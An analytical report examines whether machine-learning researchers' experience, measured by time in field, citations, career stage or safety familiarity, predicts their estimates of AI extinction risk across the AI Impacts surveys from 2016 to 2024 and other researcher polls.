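# Does practitioner experience predict views on AI risk? Evidence from surveys of machine-learning researchers

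## What is being compared: measures of experience and of risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction, with some putting the chance near zero and others above one in ten. Since 2016, survey teams have questioned thousands of people in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Some of the teams also recorded how long each respondent had worked in the field, where they had worked, and how often other scientists had cited them. These records can be used to test a common claim in public debate, that people who know the technology see its dangers differently from those who do not.

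Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, holds that experience with AI makes people less worried about it. A post in *FSD very far away due to regulations?*, a thread on a forum for Tesla owners, quotes him as saying of the physicist Stephen Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees, who both called AI an existential threat, that "they don't work in AI themselves". In his view, people who work in AI know how hard it is to get anything as far as a working product. Many researchers hold similar views. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 671 researchers how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 10.7% "almost entirely".

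The claim that experience alarms people reached a very large audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* quotes US Senator Bernie Sanders, who responded by stressing that "the very people building this technology" admit the danger and promising a bill to ban superintelligence. Like Brooks, Sanders treats the builders' closeness to the technology as the reason to believe them, but he reaches the opposite conclusion.

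Prominent AI researchers disagree about extinction risk, so citing them does not settle the question. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports the view of Meta's former chief AI scientist. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20%.

### Measures of experience

"Experience" can mean at least six things, and surveys rarely measure more than two or three of them.

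Age is the crudest measure of experience. Time in field, the number of years a respondent has worked in their area of AI, is closer to what most people have in mind. The median respondent of Grace and colleagues had worked in their area for only five years, so an analyst who splits that sample at the median would class someone with six years as "experienced". Career stage is a person's professional position: student, postdoctoral researcher, professor, or industry researcher. The academic positions have a clear order, but industry researchers have no fixed place in it.

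Citation measures record how much other scientists use a person's papers. The citation count is the total number of citations those papers have received. An h-index of 20 means that a researcher has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. Both numbers build up over a career and exclude work that a company does not publish.

That last gap matters because much of the hands-on work with the most capable models happens inside the leading laboratories that train them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Place of work can serve as only a rough measure of hands-on experience, because not everyone at a laboratory trains models.

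Safety familiarity is how well someone knows the concepts and arguments of AI safety research, as distinct from machine learning in general. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) measured it by self-report. His 111 respondents rated their familiarity with four safety terms and four machine-learning terms on a five-point scale from "Never heard of it" (0) to "Know it well" (4). One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. AI safety researchers scored higher than the others on the safety terms and slightly lower on the machine-learning terms, so "knowing the subject" covers two measures that can rank the same groups differently.

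Two invented researchers show how far this can go.

| Measure | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 59 | 28 |
| Time in field | 31 years | 4 years |
| Career stage | Full professor | Junior industry researcher |
| h-index | 62 | 7 |
| Hands-on work with the most capable models | None | Daily |
| Safety familiarity (0 to 4) | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Ruth is the more experienced on the top four rows and Omar on the bottom two. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% and Omar puts it at 15%. An analyst who ranks them by h-index will report that more experience goes with lower estimates of risk, while one who ranks them by hands-on work will report the opposite, even though both are comparing the same two people and have done the arithmetic correctly.

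Omar is a plausible example. Coxon was 27 when he resigned, and Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reports that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. He counts as a beginner by age or time in the field.

### Measures of risk

The most direct measure is a probability. Grace and colleagues worded the extinction question in three ways, and each respondent saw only one. The plain wording asks how likely it is that "future AI advances" will cause human extinction, or a disempowerment of humanity that is about as severe and lasting. Disempowerment covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The loss-of-control wording replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year wording adds "within the next 100 years"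 to the end of the plain one.

Small changes in wording like this affect the answers. Extinction through loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Yet the median answer was 10% for the loss-of-control wording and 5% for the plain wording. Respondents were randomly assigned to one wording or the other, so no one contradicted themselves, but a gap of five percentage points between two surveys may come from phrasing alone.

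Another question in the same survey asks respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI, defined below) will exist at some point. It then asks how good or bad the overall effect on humanity will be "in the long run", and respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good through neutral to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Because this question assumes that HLMI arrives, someone who doubts that it ever will can give a tiny probability on the extinction question and a large one to "extremely bad" here. The "e.g." also allows for other disasters, although Grace and colleagues suspect, from how close the answers to the two questions were, that most people had extinction or something like it in mind. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that almost all the questions match those of the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys, which makes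 comparison over time easier but also repeats any weakness in the wording.

Other surveys ask how strongly respondents agree with a statement. Field's respondents rated nine statements on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In that survey, 43% agreed that "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" and 77% agreed that "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A person can consistently think the public alarm excessive and still want engineers to take a 3% risk seriously, so we cannot convert agreement into a probability.

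Plausibility ratings have the same problem. Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll in which Cybernews asked 103 researchers how plausible it was that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Of the respondents, 30.4% chose "very plausible" and 33.3% chose "somewhat plausible". A "major risk" is not the same as extinction, and one respondent may use "somewhat plausible" to mean a 5% chance while another uses it to mean 40%.

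Finally, interviewers can ask open-ended questions. The answers show, in people's own words, what they worry about or why they don't worry, but they are hard to count and someone has to sort them. To prepare his survey, Field transcribed 42 interviews that Vael Gates had held with AI experts, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections to the case for existential risk, and rewrote the nine most prominent as the statements above. Turning interview answers into set statements makes responses comparable, but it limits in advance what respondents can say.

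### Why a timeline is not a risk estimate

Grace and colleagues define HLMI as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They ask respondents to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not it is adopted. A timeline forecast is an estimate of when a level of capability like this will arrive and does not cover what happens next.

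The relation between the two is easiest to see as a product. If the catastrophe can come only through HLMI, and comes soon after it or not at all, then

P(catastrophe by 2050) = P(HLMI by 2050) × P(catastrophe, given HLMI).

A researcher who expects HLMI later can still see more risk from it. Suppose one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 2% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the two gives a 1.8% chance of catastrophe from HLMI that arrives by 2050. For a colleague who puts those chances at 20% and 30%, the result is 6%, more than three times as high.

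Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive have also changed without a matching change in forecasts of risk. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which pooled respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2047, while the median answer to the plain extinction question stayed at 5%.

Timelines and views on risk do overlap when a question has a deadline. Anyone who expects HLMI in 150 years should give a low answer to the hundred-year wording, however dangerous they think HLMI will be. Some agreement items combine the two. One statement in Field's survey is "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", with AGI (artificial general intelligence) defined as AI that does science and engineering research better than the best human scientists. Agreeing with it is partly a forecast and partly a judgement about priorities.

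### Median, mean and the share at 10% or more

Suppose ten researchers answer the extinction question like this:

0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 90%

The median is the middle of the ordered list. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the total, 147, divided by ten, or 14.7%. Most of that comes from one person, who answered 90%. If that person had answered 50%, the mean would drop to 10.7% and the median would stay at 5%. Four of the ten people, or 40%, gave an answer of at least 10%.

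So "researchers put the risk at 5%", "researchers put the risk at about 15%" and "four in ten researchers see at least a 10% risk" can all describe the same set of answers. The real figures are similar. For the plain wording, Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Journalists have confused the two. Felton (2024), in *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity*, called the 5% the "mean prediction".

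The invented answers are round numbers, as people's estimates of such things usually are. People who answer 10% have not calculated it precisely enough to rule out 9%. The estimates from prominent figures that Axios collected in September 2026 were 10%, 20% and 25%, and the article adds that inside a laboratory 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

Clustering can make the median change sharply when only a few answers change. If two of the three people at 5% had said 10% instead, the median of the ten answers would double to 10%, while the mean would rise from 14.7% to 15.7%. Clustering can also hide a difference between groups, since two groups may both have a median of 5% even if one has far more people at 20% and above.

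The share of respondents above a threshold is also hard to interpret when many of them answer with exactly that number. In the invented set, 40% give *at least* 10%, but only 20% give *more than* 10%. Grace and colleagues describe the same results both ways. In their text, between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave answers "greater than 10%", but their chart uses "10% or higher". The shares must include people who answered exactly 10%, because if more than half of a group had answered above 10%, the group's median would also be above 10%, and none of the three wordings had a median above 10%.

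### What each claim predicts

If experience calms people, respondents with more of it should have a lower median and mean on the extinction question, a smaller share of them should answer 10% or more, and they should be more likely to agree that others overstate the risk. On Brooks's narrower account, people are calmed by the work of getting systems to function, so hands-on work should matter more than age or citations. The difficulty of that work should first affect timelines, because a researcher who has learned that everything takes longer than planned has a reason to expect HLMI later, and so to give a lower answer to the hundred-year version of the question. It is less clear why the same lesson should lower an answer to the version with no deadline.

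If experience alarms people, more experienced researchers should give higher estimates of risk, and in Sanders's version the effect should be strongest among those who build the most capable models. Years in the field might not predict estimates, because three decades of work on other kinds of AI give no special insight into the newest systems. A variant of the claim is that people become worried through exposure to the arguments for worrying, rather than through practice. In that case, familiarity with AI safety should predict high estimates, but general machine-learning experience need not.

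Neither Brooks nor Sanders phrased his claim for testing. Brooks compares people inside AI with people outside it. A survey of researchers includes only insiders, so it can show whether those with more experience worry less, but not whether researchers as a group worry less than everyone else. Sanders makes no comparison, and every builder of AI could acknowledge a 5% risk and still be less worried than the average voter. To show that people closer to the technology are more alarmed, a survey would have to find higher risk estimates among builders than in a comparable group further away. Even then, worried people may have sought out that kind of work. Both claims could be true, since estimates could fall with years in the field and rise with access to the newest models, as they do for Ruth and Omar.

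## The AI Impacts surveys of conference authors, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Each survey sampled people who had recently published at a leading machine learning or AI conference, and most of the questions have stayed the same. The four surveys collected more than 5,400 responses, so they are an obvious place to look for a link between experience and estimates of extinction risk. Grace and her co-authors found only a weak link where they measured it, and they measured it less often than one might expect.

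### The four waves

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first wave. The team wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. For the 2022 wave, the team contacted only a random half of the people who had published at the same two conferences, because it was sharing its email addresses with another survey. For 2023, Grace and colleagues added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. In a pilot, they offered $50 to some people and nothing to others. The group offered money replied at a much higher rate, so they then offered it to everyone.

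The team ran the fourth wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio, a Hungarian financial news site, reports that 2,052 people replied to 19,874 invitations and that 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 2,778 respondents for 2023, so its description of the 2024 wave as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time cannot be right.

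| Wave | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to June 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| October 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | Six venues, 2023 | 1,580 | 10% (before removals) |

Adding four venues could by itself have changed the results. To check, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 58% of the total, with the rest. The two groups' forecasts for HLMI differed by about three months, so the added venues do not explain the 13-year shift in that forecast between 2022 and 2023. But each wave is a new sample, so a change between waves may mean that researchers changed their minds or only that different researchers replied.

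Most respondents were fairly new to the field. The median respondent had a career of six years in 2016, and had spent five years in their area of AI in 2023. So at least half of the 2023 sample had entered their area in about 2018 or later, when neural networks already dominated machine learning. Any estimate of the effect of twenty or thirty years' experience therefore depends on a small minority of respondents.

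The team gave each person a random selection of the questions to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. In 2023 it collected 1,714 usable forecasts for HLMI. For the extinction question, 1,321 people answered the plain wording, 661 the loss-of-control wording and 655 the hundred-year wording. Everyone also received the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, which included an "extremely bad" outcome. AI Impacts' *FAQ* points out that everyone who completed the survey therefore gave a probability for something like extinction twice, in two formats.

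Because respondents were randomly assigned to question wordings, a gap between the answers to two wordings is unlikely to come from a difference in who saw them. Splitting respondents this way also leaves fewer answers to each question, so an analyst comparing veterans with newcomers on the loss-of-control wording has only 661 people to divide up.

### Estimates of risk in each wave

The 2016 questionnaire had no extinction question, only the one about the long-run impact of HLMI. The two kinds of question have given these results:

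| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcome, assuming HLMI | median 5% | median 5%, mean 14% | median 5%, mean 9% | – |
| Extinction, plain wording | not asked | median 5%, mean 15.7% | median 5%, mean 16.2% | median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Extinction, loss-of-control wording | not asked | median 10%, mean 20.5% | median 10%, mean 19.4% | – |
| Extinction, hundred-year wording | not asked | not asked | median 5%, mean 14.4% | – |

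The 2024 figures come from Portfolio, which gives separate results only for the plain wording.

The medians did not change up to 2023. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* noted that the 5% for "extremely bad" matched the 2016 figure. The 2022 means are less precise than their decimal places suggest, since only 149 people answered the plain wording that year. With a standard deviation of 22.1 percentage points, the standard error of the mean for that wording is 22.1/√149, or about 1.8 points, so 15.7% and 16.2% are practically the same result.

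The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The answers about extinction show no similar fall. The 2023 respondents also gave extinction a higher mean (16.2%) than "extremely bad" (9%), which is strange because only the impact question assumes that HLMI arrives. The format may be responsible, because people who have to divide 100% among five outcomes may give the worst one less than they would if they considered it alone. Whatever the cause, analysts should not compare one group's answers to the impact question with another group's answers to the extinction question.

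In 2024 the median answer to the plain wording doubled, from 5% to 10%, but opinion may have changed only slightly. In 2023, 47% of the people who saw this wording answered 10% or more. Because many answers cluster at 5% and 10%, the median moves from 5% to 10% once that share reaches about half.

Combining the three wordings gives a better estimate of the change. Portfolio reports that the 1,489 people who answered one of the three in 2024 gave a mean of 18.2%, and that 51% of them gave at least 10%. Weighting the 2023 results by the number of people who answered each wording gives a mean of 16.6% and a share of about 47%. So the mean rose by 1.6 percentage points and the share by four or five. If the answers were as widely spread in 2024 as in 2023, a rise of 1.6 points is about twice its standard error, which is just enough to distinguish it from chance. The mix of wordings may also have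 differed between the years.

Opinion on AI safety research changed much more, and earlier. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to prioritize this research more than it did. That share was 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Most of the increase came while the median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%.

Portfolio gives the 2024 results for the whole sample and does not break them down by time in field, citations or career stage. The comparisons by experience come from the 2016 and 2023 waves.

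### Experience and timelines

Most of the formal testing concerns timelines. For HLMI, each respondent supplied three pairs of numbers, each pair matching a year with a probability that HLMI would be feasible by then. The team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and then averaged the curves:

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability that person i assigns to HLMI arriving by year t, and n is the number of people. The group's 50% date is the year in which F(t) reaches one half. This method gives a date of 2061 for the 2016 wave, 2060 for 2022, 2047 for 2023 and 2042 for 2024.

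Grace and colleagues tested whether experience predicted these forecasts in the 2016 wave. They regressed the logarithm of the number of years each respondent expected to wait for an even chance of HLMI on gender, citation count, seniority (years since starting a PhD), region of undergraduate study and question version. Neither seniority (p = 0.47) nor citation count (p = 0.45) had a statistically significant effect when the other factors were held fixed.

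The size of the estimates is more informative than the p-values. The coefficient for seniority was 0.097 per standard deviation. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a researcher one standard deviation more senior expected to wait e^0.097 = 1.10 times as long, or 10% longer. The standard error was 0.131, which gives a 95% interval from about 15% shorter to 42% longer. If the typical forecast is 40 years, the 95% interval for the more senior researcher's forecast would be 34 to 57 years. For citations, the expected wait was 10% shorter per standard deviation, with an interval from 30% shorter to 17% longer.

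The 2016 data do not rule out a modest effect of experience on timelines, in either direction, but they make a very large one unlikely. For comparison, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those whose first degree was from North America expected it in 74.

In 2023 the result was the same. Grace and colleagues divided respondents into quarters, first by time in field and then by citation count, and drew the average HLMI forecast curve for each quarter. Neither measure had a significant effect on the forecasts. They report this in the captions of two charts, without giving an effect estimate or an interval.

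These two null results are based on only 208 respondents for time in field and 229 for citations, although 1,714 people gave usable forecasts. The quarters contain between 36 and 65 people each. The numbers are probably this small because the team looked up citation counts and PhD dates by hand, from public sources, for a random sample of 369 respondents. About 62% of all respondents gave a usable forecast for HLMI, and 62% of 369 is about 228, almost exactly the number in the citation chart. The team did find a difference by region, for which it had data on 1,609 people. Respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else.

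A small effect of experience could easily go unnoticed among 208 people whose forecasts range from a few years to never. The phrasing of the question had a large effect. Half of the respondents gave the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and their answers put that date 17 years away. The other half gave the probability that HLMI would arrive within a set number of years, and their answers put the 50% date 34 years away. No measure of experience in any of the waves had an effect close to the size of this difference.

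In 2023 the team asked respondents whether their own area had progressed faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. Of those who answered, 60% said the second half and 17% the first, compared with 67% and 10% in 2016. Brooks argues that practical work teaches people how slowly things go, but most of these researchers remembered progress speeding up, which may partly explain why longer experience does not go with clearly later forecasts.

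### Seniority and extremely bad outcomes

Neither the preprint of January 2024 nor the journal version of October 2025 tests whether time in field or citation count predicts answers to the extinction question. The nearest substitute in the journal version is a table based on the other risk question. In it, Grace and colleagues give the share of researchers in several senior groups who put at least a 5% probability on "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" impacts from HLMI. The share among all participants was 57.8%.

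| Measure | Least selective group | Middle group | Most selective group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 100 or more: 62.3% | 1,000 or more: 59.0% | 10,000 or more: 56.3% |
| Start of PhD | By 2018: 58.8% | By 2013: 58.5% | By 2003: 54.7% |
| Time in current field | 5 years or more: 54.4% | 10 years or more: 51.4% | 20 years or more: 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority "had little effect", which is a fair description for citations and PhD dates. The most cited researchers are within two percentage points of the whole sample, and those who started a PhD by 2003 are about three points below it.

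Time in field is a different matter. The share falls at each step, and among people with at least 20 years in their field it is almost ten points below the overall figure. The true contrast between veterans and newcomers is probably larger still, because the groups overlap. Someone with 25 years in the field counts in all three groups, and the overall figure includes veterans too. We can estimate the share among newcomers. If half of the respondents had at least five years in the field, and 54.4% of them gave 5% or more, then the other half must have had a share of about 61% for the total to come to 57.8%:

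(54.4% + 61.2%) / 2 = 57.8%

That would make the gap between people with less than five years and people with at least twenty about 13 points. This assumes that the median of five years is based on the same measure of time as the table, which seems likely.

The table has no group sizes or margins of error, so it is unclear whether chance could explain this gap. If 100 respondents had at least 20 years in the field, the margin of error on their 48.0% would be roughly ten points either way, wide enough to include the overall figure. With 300 respondents, it would be under six points, and the difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

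The choice of 5% as the cut-off also matters. It is both the median answer and the most natural small round number to write down, so a researcher who answers 3% and a colleague who answers 5% are counted on opposite sides. The gap may reflect many small differences of that kind. In the longest-serving group, 48% gave 5% or more, so the group's median was below 5%, but it would be wrong to say that these researchers dismissed the risk.

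The question behind this table is useful for testing whether experience makes researchers less worried, because it assumes that HLMI will arrive. A veteran who expects HLMI a century from now therefore has no reason to give a lower answer. If the fall with time in field is real, it reflects how dangerous respondents think HLMI would be. But the table cannot separate the effect of years of work from that of generation, and it does not adjust for region or workplace.

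Grace and colleagues also tested whether gender, region, PhD start year, citations and work in industry or academia were associated with beliefs about when HLMI would arrive or how it would turn out, using the random sample of respondents they had looked up. Most of these factors had no statistically significant association. The exceptions they name are region for timing and gender for outcomes, with women expecting both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes less than men did. By implication, neither citations nor PhD start year predicted views on how HLMI would turn out. But the test covered at most 369 people, so it has the same weakness as the charts of timelines.

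A proper test on the extinction question would not need another survey. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the plain wording, and their answers had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Suppose an analyst knew the time in field of all of them and split them into two equal halves. The standard error of the difference between the two means would be

23 × √(1/660 + 1/660) ≈ 1.3 percentage points,

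so a gap of about two and a half points would be enough to show up. If the analyst had the information for only half of these people, the gap would have to be about three and a half points. Grace and colleagues have posted the anonymised answers online, and in December 2024 AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the 2023 survey together with its code.

### Industry, academia and region

The journal version does divide answers to the extinction question by workplace, by region and by how much thought respondents had given to the subject.

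Researchers in industry and academia both had a median of 5%, and both also had a median of 5% for "extremely bad" outcomes of HLMI. Researchers in industry gave medians of 12.75% for "extremely good" outcomes and 30% for "on balance good" ones, compared with 10% and 25% in academia. Judging by the medians, researchers in industry were slightly more optimistic about the benefits but no less worried about the worst case.

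Two groups with the same median can still differ in how many high answers they give. "Industry" is also a broad category, which includes researchers at banks and car makers as well as those who train the largest language models. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the 2024 wave think the leading laboratories are under-represented, because they publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts draws its samples.

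Answers differed more by region than by workplace. The median answer to the extinction question was 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those from North America and Europe. No measure of seniority in the published tables is associated with a gap that large in the median.

The regional gap disappears on the question that assumes HLMI, where respondents educated in Asia and in North America both gave "extremely bad" a median of 5%. One possible explanation is that respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI sooner, and some may have been surer that it would come at all, which would raise their answers only on the question that doesn't assume HLMI. The medians are too coarse to confirm this, but an analyst comparing experienced and inexperienced researchers on the extinction question would also have to separate beliefs about whether HLMI will arrive from beliefs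 about its effects.

### Prior thought, and a conflict in the figures

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. This differs from experience in the usual sense, because a first-year doctoral student may have thought about these impacts more than a professor with a long list of publications. Only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents chose the top answer, "a great deal".

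On the extinction question, the median answer was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" and 5% among those who had thought little or very little. Few people answer 9%, so the first group probably divided almost evenly between answers of 10% or more and lower answers.

The results for the other risk question, about the long-run impact of HLMI, look far more dramatic, and they contain a mistake. Two tables in the paper's appendix summarize the same two groups' answers. One gives the share of each group that put more than 10% on an outcome, and the other gives each group's median.

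| | Thought less | Thought more |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |
| Gave "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |

The two figures for the people who had thought more cannot both be right. If their median for "extremely bad" was 5%, at most half of them can have answered more than 10%, but the first table gives that share as 71%.

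The figures for "extremely good" are also inconsistent. Among people who had thought more, a median of 15% means at least half answered 15% or more, but only 41% reportedly answered more than 10%. Among people who had thought less, a median of 10% means at most half answered more than 10%, but the table has 68%. Only one of the four pairs of figures, 34% and 5%, is consistent.

The survey asked about prior thought twice, once about when HLMI would arrive and once about its social impacts. Even if the two tables used different questions to form the groups, the 71% is not believable. The group that had thought more contained 1,113 people, and 71% of them is 790. The group that had thought less contained 621, and 34% of them is 211. Together, about 1,000 people would have given "extremely bad" more than 10%. But in the whole sample of 2,704, only 38%, or about 1,030 people, gave it 10% or more.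 That leaves about 30 such people among the remaining 970, most of whom presumably chose the middle answer on how much they had thought. The share would then fall from 34% among people who had thought little to 3% in the middle group, and rise to 71% among those who had thought a lot.

Swapping the columns of the first table would correct the figures for "extremely good", since 68% would then go with a median of 15% and 41% with a median of 10%. It would not correct those for "extremely bad", because 71% is impossible for either group if both had a median of 5%.

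Another guess is that the percentages for "extremely bad" are the shares of people who answered *at least 5%*. The combined share for the two groups would then be 57.7%, almost exactly the 57.8% reported for all participants, and 71% would be compatible with a median of 5%. But only 34% of the people who had thought less would then have answered 5% or more, so their median would have to be below 5%. No single correction makes all the numbers agree.

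The 71% and the median of 5% appear in both the preprint and the journal version published 21 months later. In the journal text, Grace and colleagues cite the appendix for the claim that people who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, but the medians in the appendix show no difference between the groups on that question.

A recount from the public data would settle the matter. Until then, the comparison of 71% with 34% is not usable, and the only evidence that people who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates is the difference between the medians of 9% and 5% on the extinction question. As Grace and colleagues point out, that difference may exist because worried people spend more time thinking about the subject.

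## Other questionnaires sent to AI researchers

A link between seniority and concern about AI would be more convincing if it appeared in several samples and with differently worded questions. Between 2019 and 2024, three more teams surveyed AI researchers. They asked when machines would match people at paid work, whether an AI catastrophe is plausible this century, and what worries researchers most.

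### A catastrophe as bad as nuclear war

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of people working in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language and from which large language models grew. In May and June 2022, about half a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, respondents were asked whether they agreed with 32 statements. One was that it is "plausible" that the decisions of AI systems could lead to a disaster this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", and 36% of those who took a side agreed.

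That figure includes people with only a slight leaning. The scale had four points and no neutral midpoint, and respondents were instructed to choose "weakly agree" or "weakly disagree" if they had any preference. The figure excludes anyone who called the question ill-posed, felt insufficiently informed or preferred not to answer.

As in the Cybernews poll, respondents may also have taken "plausible" to mean very different probabilities. A catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war need not kill everyone, so agreeing should be easier than giving extinction a high probability. But the catastrophe also has to happen this century and result from decisions made by AI systems. Some respondents objected that AI systems do not make decisions, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the system. A researcher who thinks so could disagree with the statement and still be very worried.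 Others wrote that they would have agreed with something milder than nuclear war, so Michael and colleagues think that 36% understates how many are seriously concerned about harm from AI.

The survey also asked respondents to guess how many of their colleagues would agree with each statement. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, the peer-reviewed version, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) report an average guess of 37% for this statement, which was almost exactly right. On other topics the guesses were far off. Respondents expected 47% to agree that scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in NLP, but only 17% did. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues also warn that views on artificial general intelligence and scaling may have changed since mid-2022 because of models such as GPT-4.

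The sample was well suited to studying seniority. Of the 327 respondents in the target group, 41% were faculty or senior managers, 23% were junior professionals such as postdoctoral researchers, and 33% were doctoral students. Two in five had published their first NLP research by 2014. To attract senior people, the team had written personally to 568 authors with at least eight recent papers at the field's main venues. The sample was less balanced in other ways. The 327 were only about 5% of the people who qualified, and 37% of them had heard of the survey through Twitter. In addition, 58% lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main professional association.

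Michael and colleagues report that answers about catastrophe did not differ by career stage, job sector or region, but did differ by gender and minority status. Among women, 46% agreed, as did 53% of the people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP. Men made up 67% of the sample and women 25%, so roughly 32% of men must have agreed. They suggest that women and minorities may be more pessimistic because present-day technology has harmed them disproportionately. If they are right, people's answers are influenced by how technology has affected them rather than by their experience of building it.

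The lack of a reported difference is weak evidence that there was none, because the team did report large gaps by sector and region on other statements. For example, 82% of academics but 58% of industry researchers thought private firms had too much influence on the field, and 61% of respondents in the United States but 31% in Europe thought that a model trained only on text could understand language. The team would probably have reported a gap that large on catastrophe too.

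The paper's list of the ten strongest correlations between demographic groups and answers allows a rougher but more explicit estimate. The weakest correlations on the list are 0.19, and one of these is between minority status and agreeing that a catastrophe is plausible. No career stage appears on the list. So the correlation between being faculty or a senior manager and agreeing with the statement can be at most about 0.19 in either direction. For two yes-or-no variables, we can convert a correlation *r* into a difference between two shares:

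difference = r × √(0.36 × 0.64) / √(0.41 × 0.59) ≈ 0.98r

Here 0.36 is the share who agreed and 0.41 the share who were senior. A correlation of 0.19 corresponds to a gap of about 19 percentage points, such as 25% agreement among senior people and 44% among everyone else. The conversion is approximate because Michael and colleagues ranked the answers on five levels rather than two. They calculated that any correlation above 0.11, or a gap of about 11 points, is statistically significant. A gap of 15 points would therefore have been significant but could still be missing from the list.

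Seniority appears once in the results, in an analysis of which opinions tend to go together. Respondents with more than 20 publications were more likely to hold a set of views that Michael and colleagues call "Jaded Empiricism", which includes the belief that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value. Views on catastrophe are not among the main features of this set, which accounts for only 4% of the variation in answers.

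Respondents' other opinions predicted their views on catastrophe better than any demographic category did. A catastrophe seemed plausible to 32% of those who expected NLP research to have a good effect on the world, compared with 60% of those who did not.

### The same people, three years later

In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed machine-learning researchers in late 2019, mainly about timelines. They contacted all 2,652 authors at the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and 20% replied. Respondents had a lower average h-index than non-respondents. On the survey's main target, human-level machine intelligence, 289 people gave forecasts. The team defined this as machines collectively being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them, which is slightly easier to reach than high-level machine intelligence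 (HLMI). The combined forecast gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2034, 50% by 2060 and 90% by 2107.

Zhang and colleagues found no significant association between these forecasts and years since a respondent's first degree, citation count, working in academia rather than industry, or familiarity with AI safety. The coefficient for years since the first degree was −0.089 (standard error 0.077). The outcome is the logarithm of the expected wait, so each additional unit of seniority went with a wait about 9% shorter, with a 95% interval from 21% shorter to 6% longer. Zhang and colleagues do not give the unit, but it is probably one standard deviation. If it were one year, someone twenty years more senior would expect a wait only a sixth as long, which is hard to believe.

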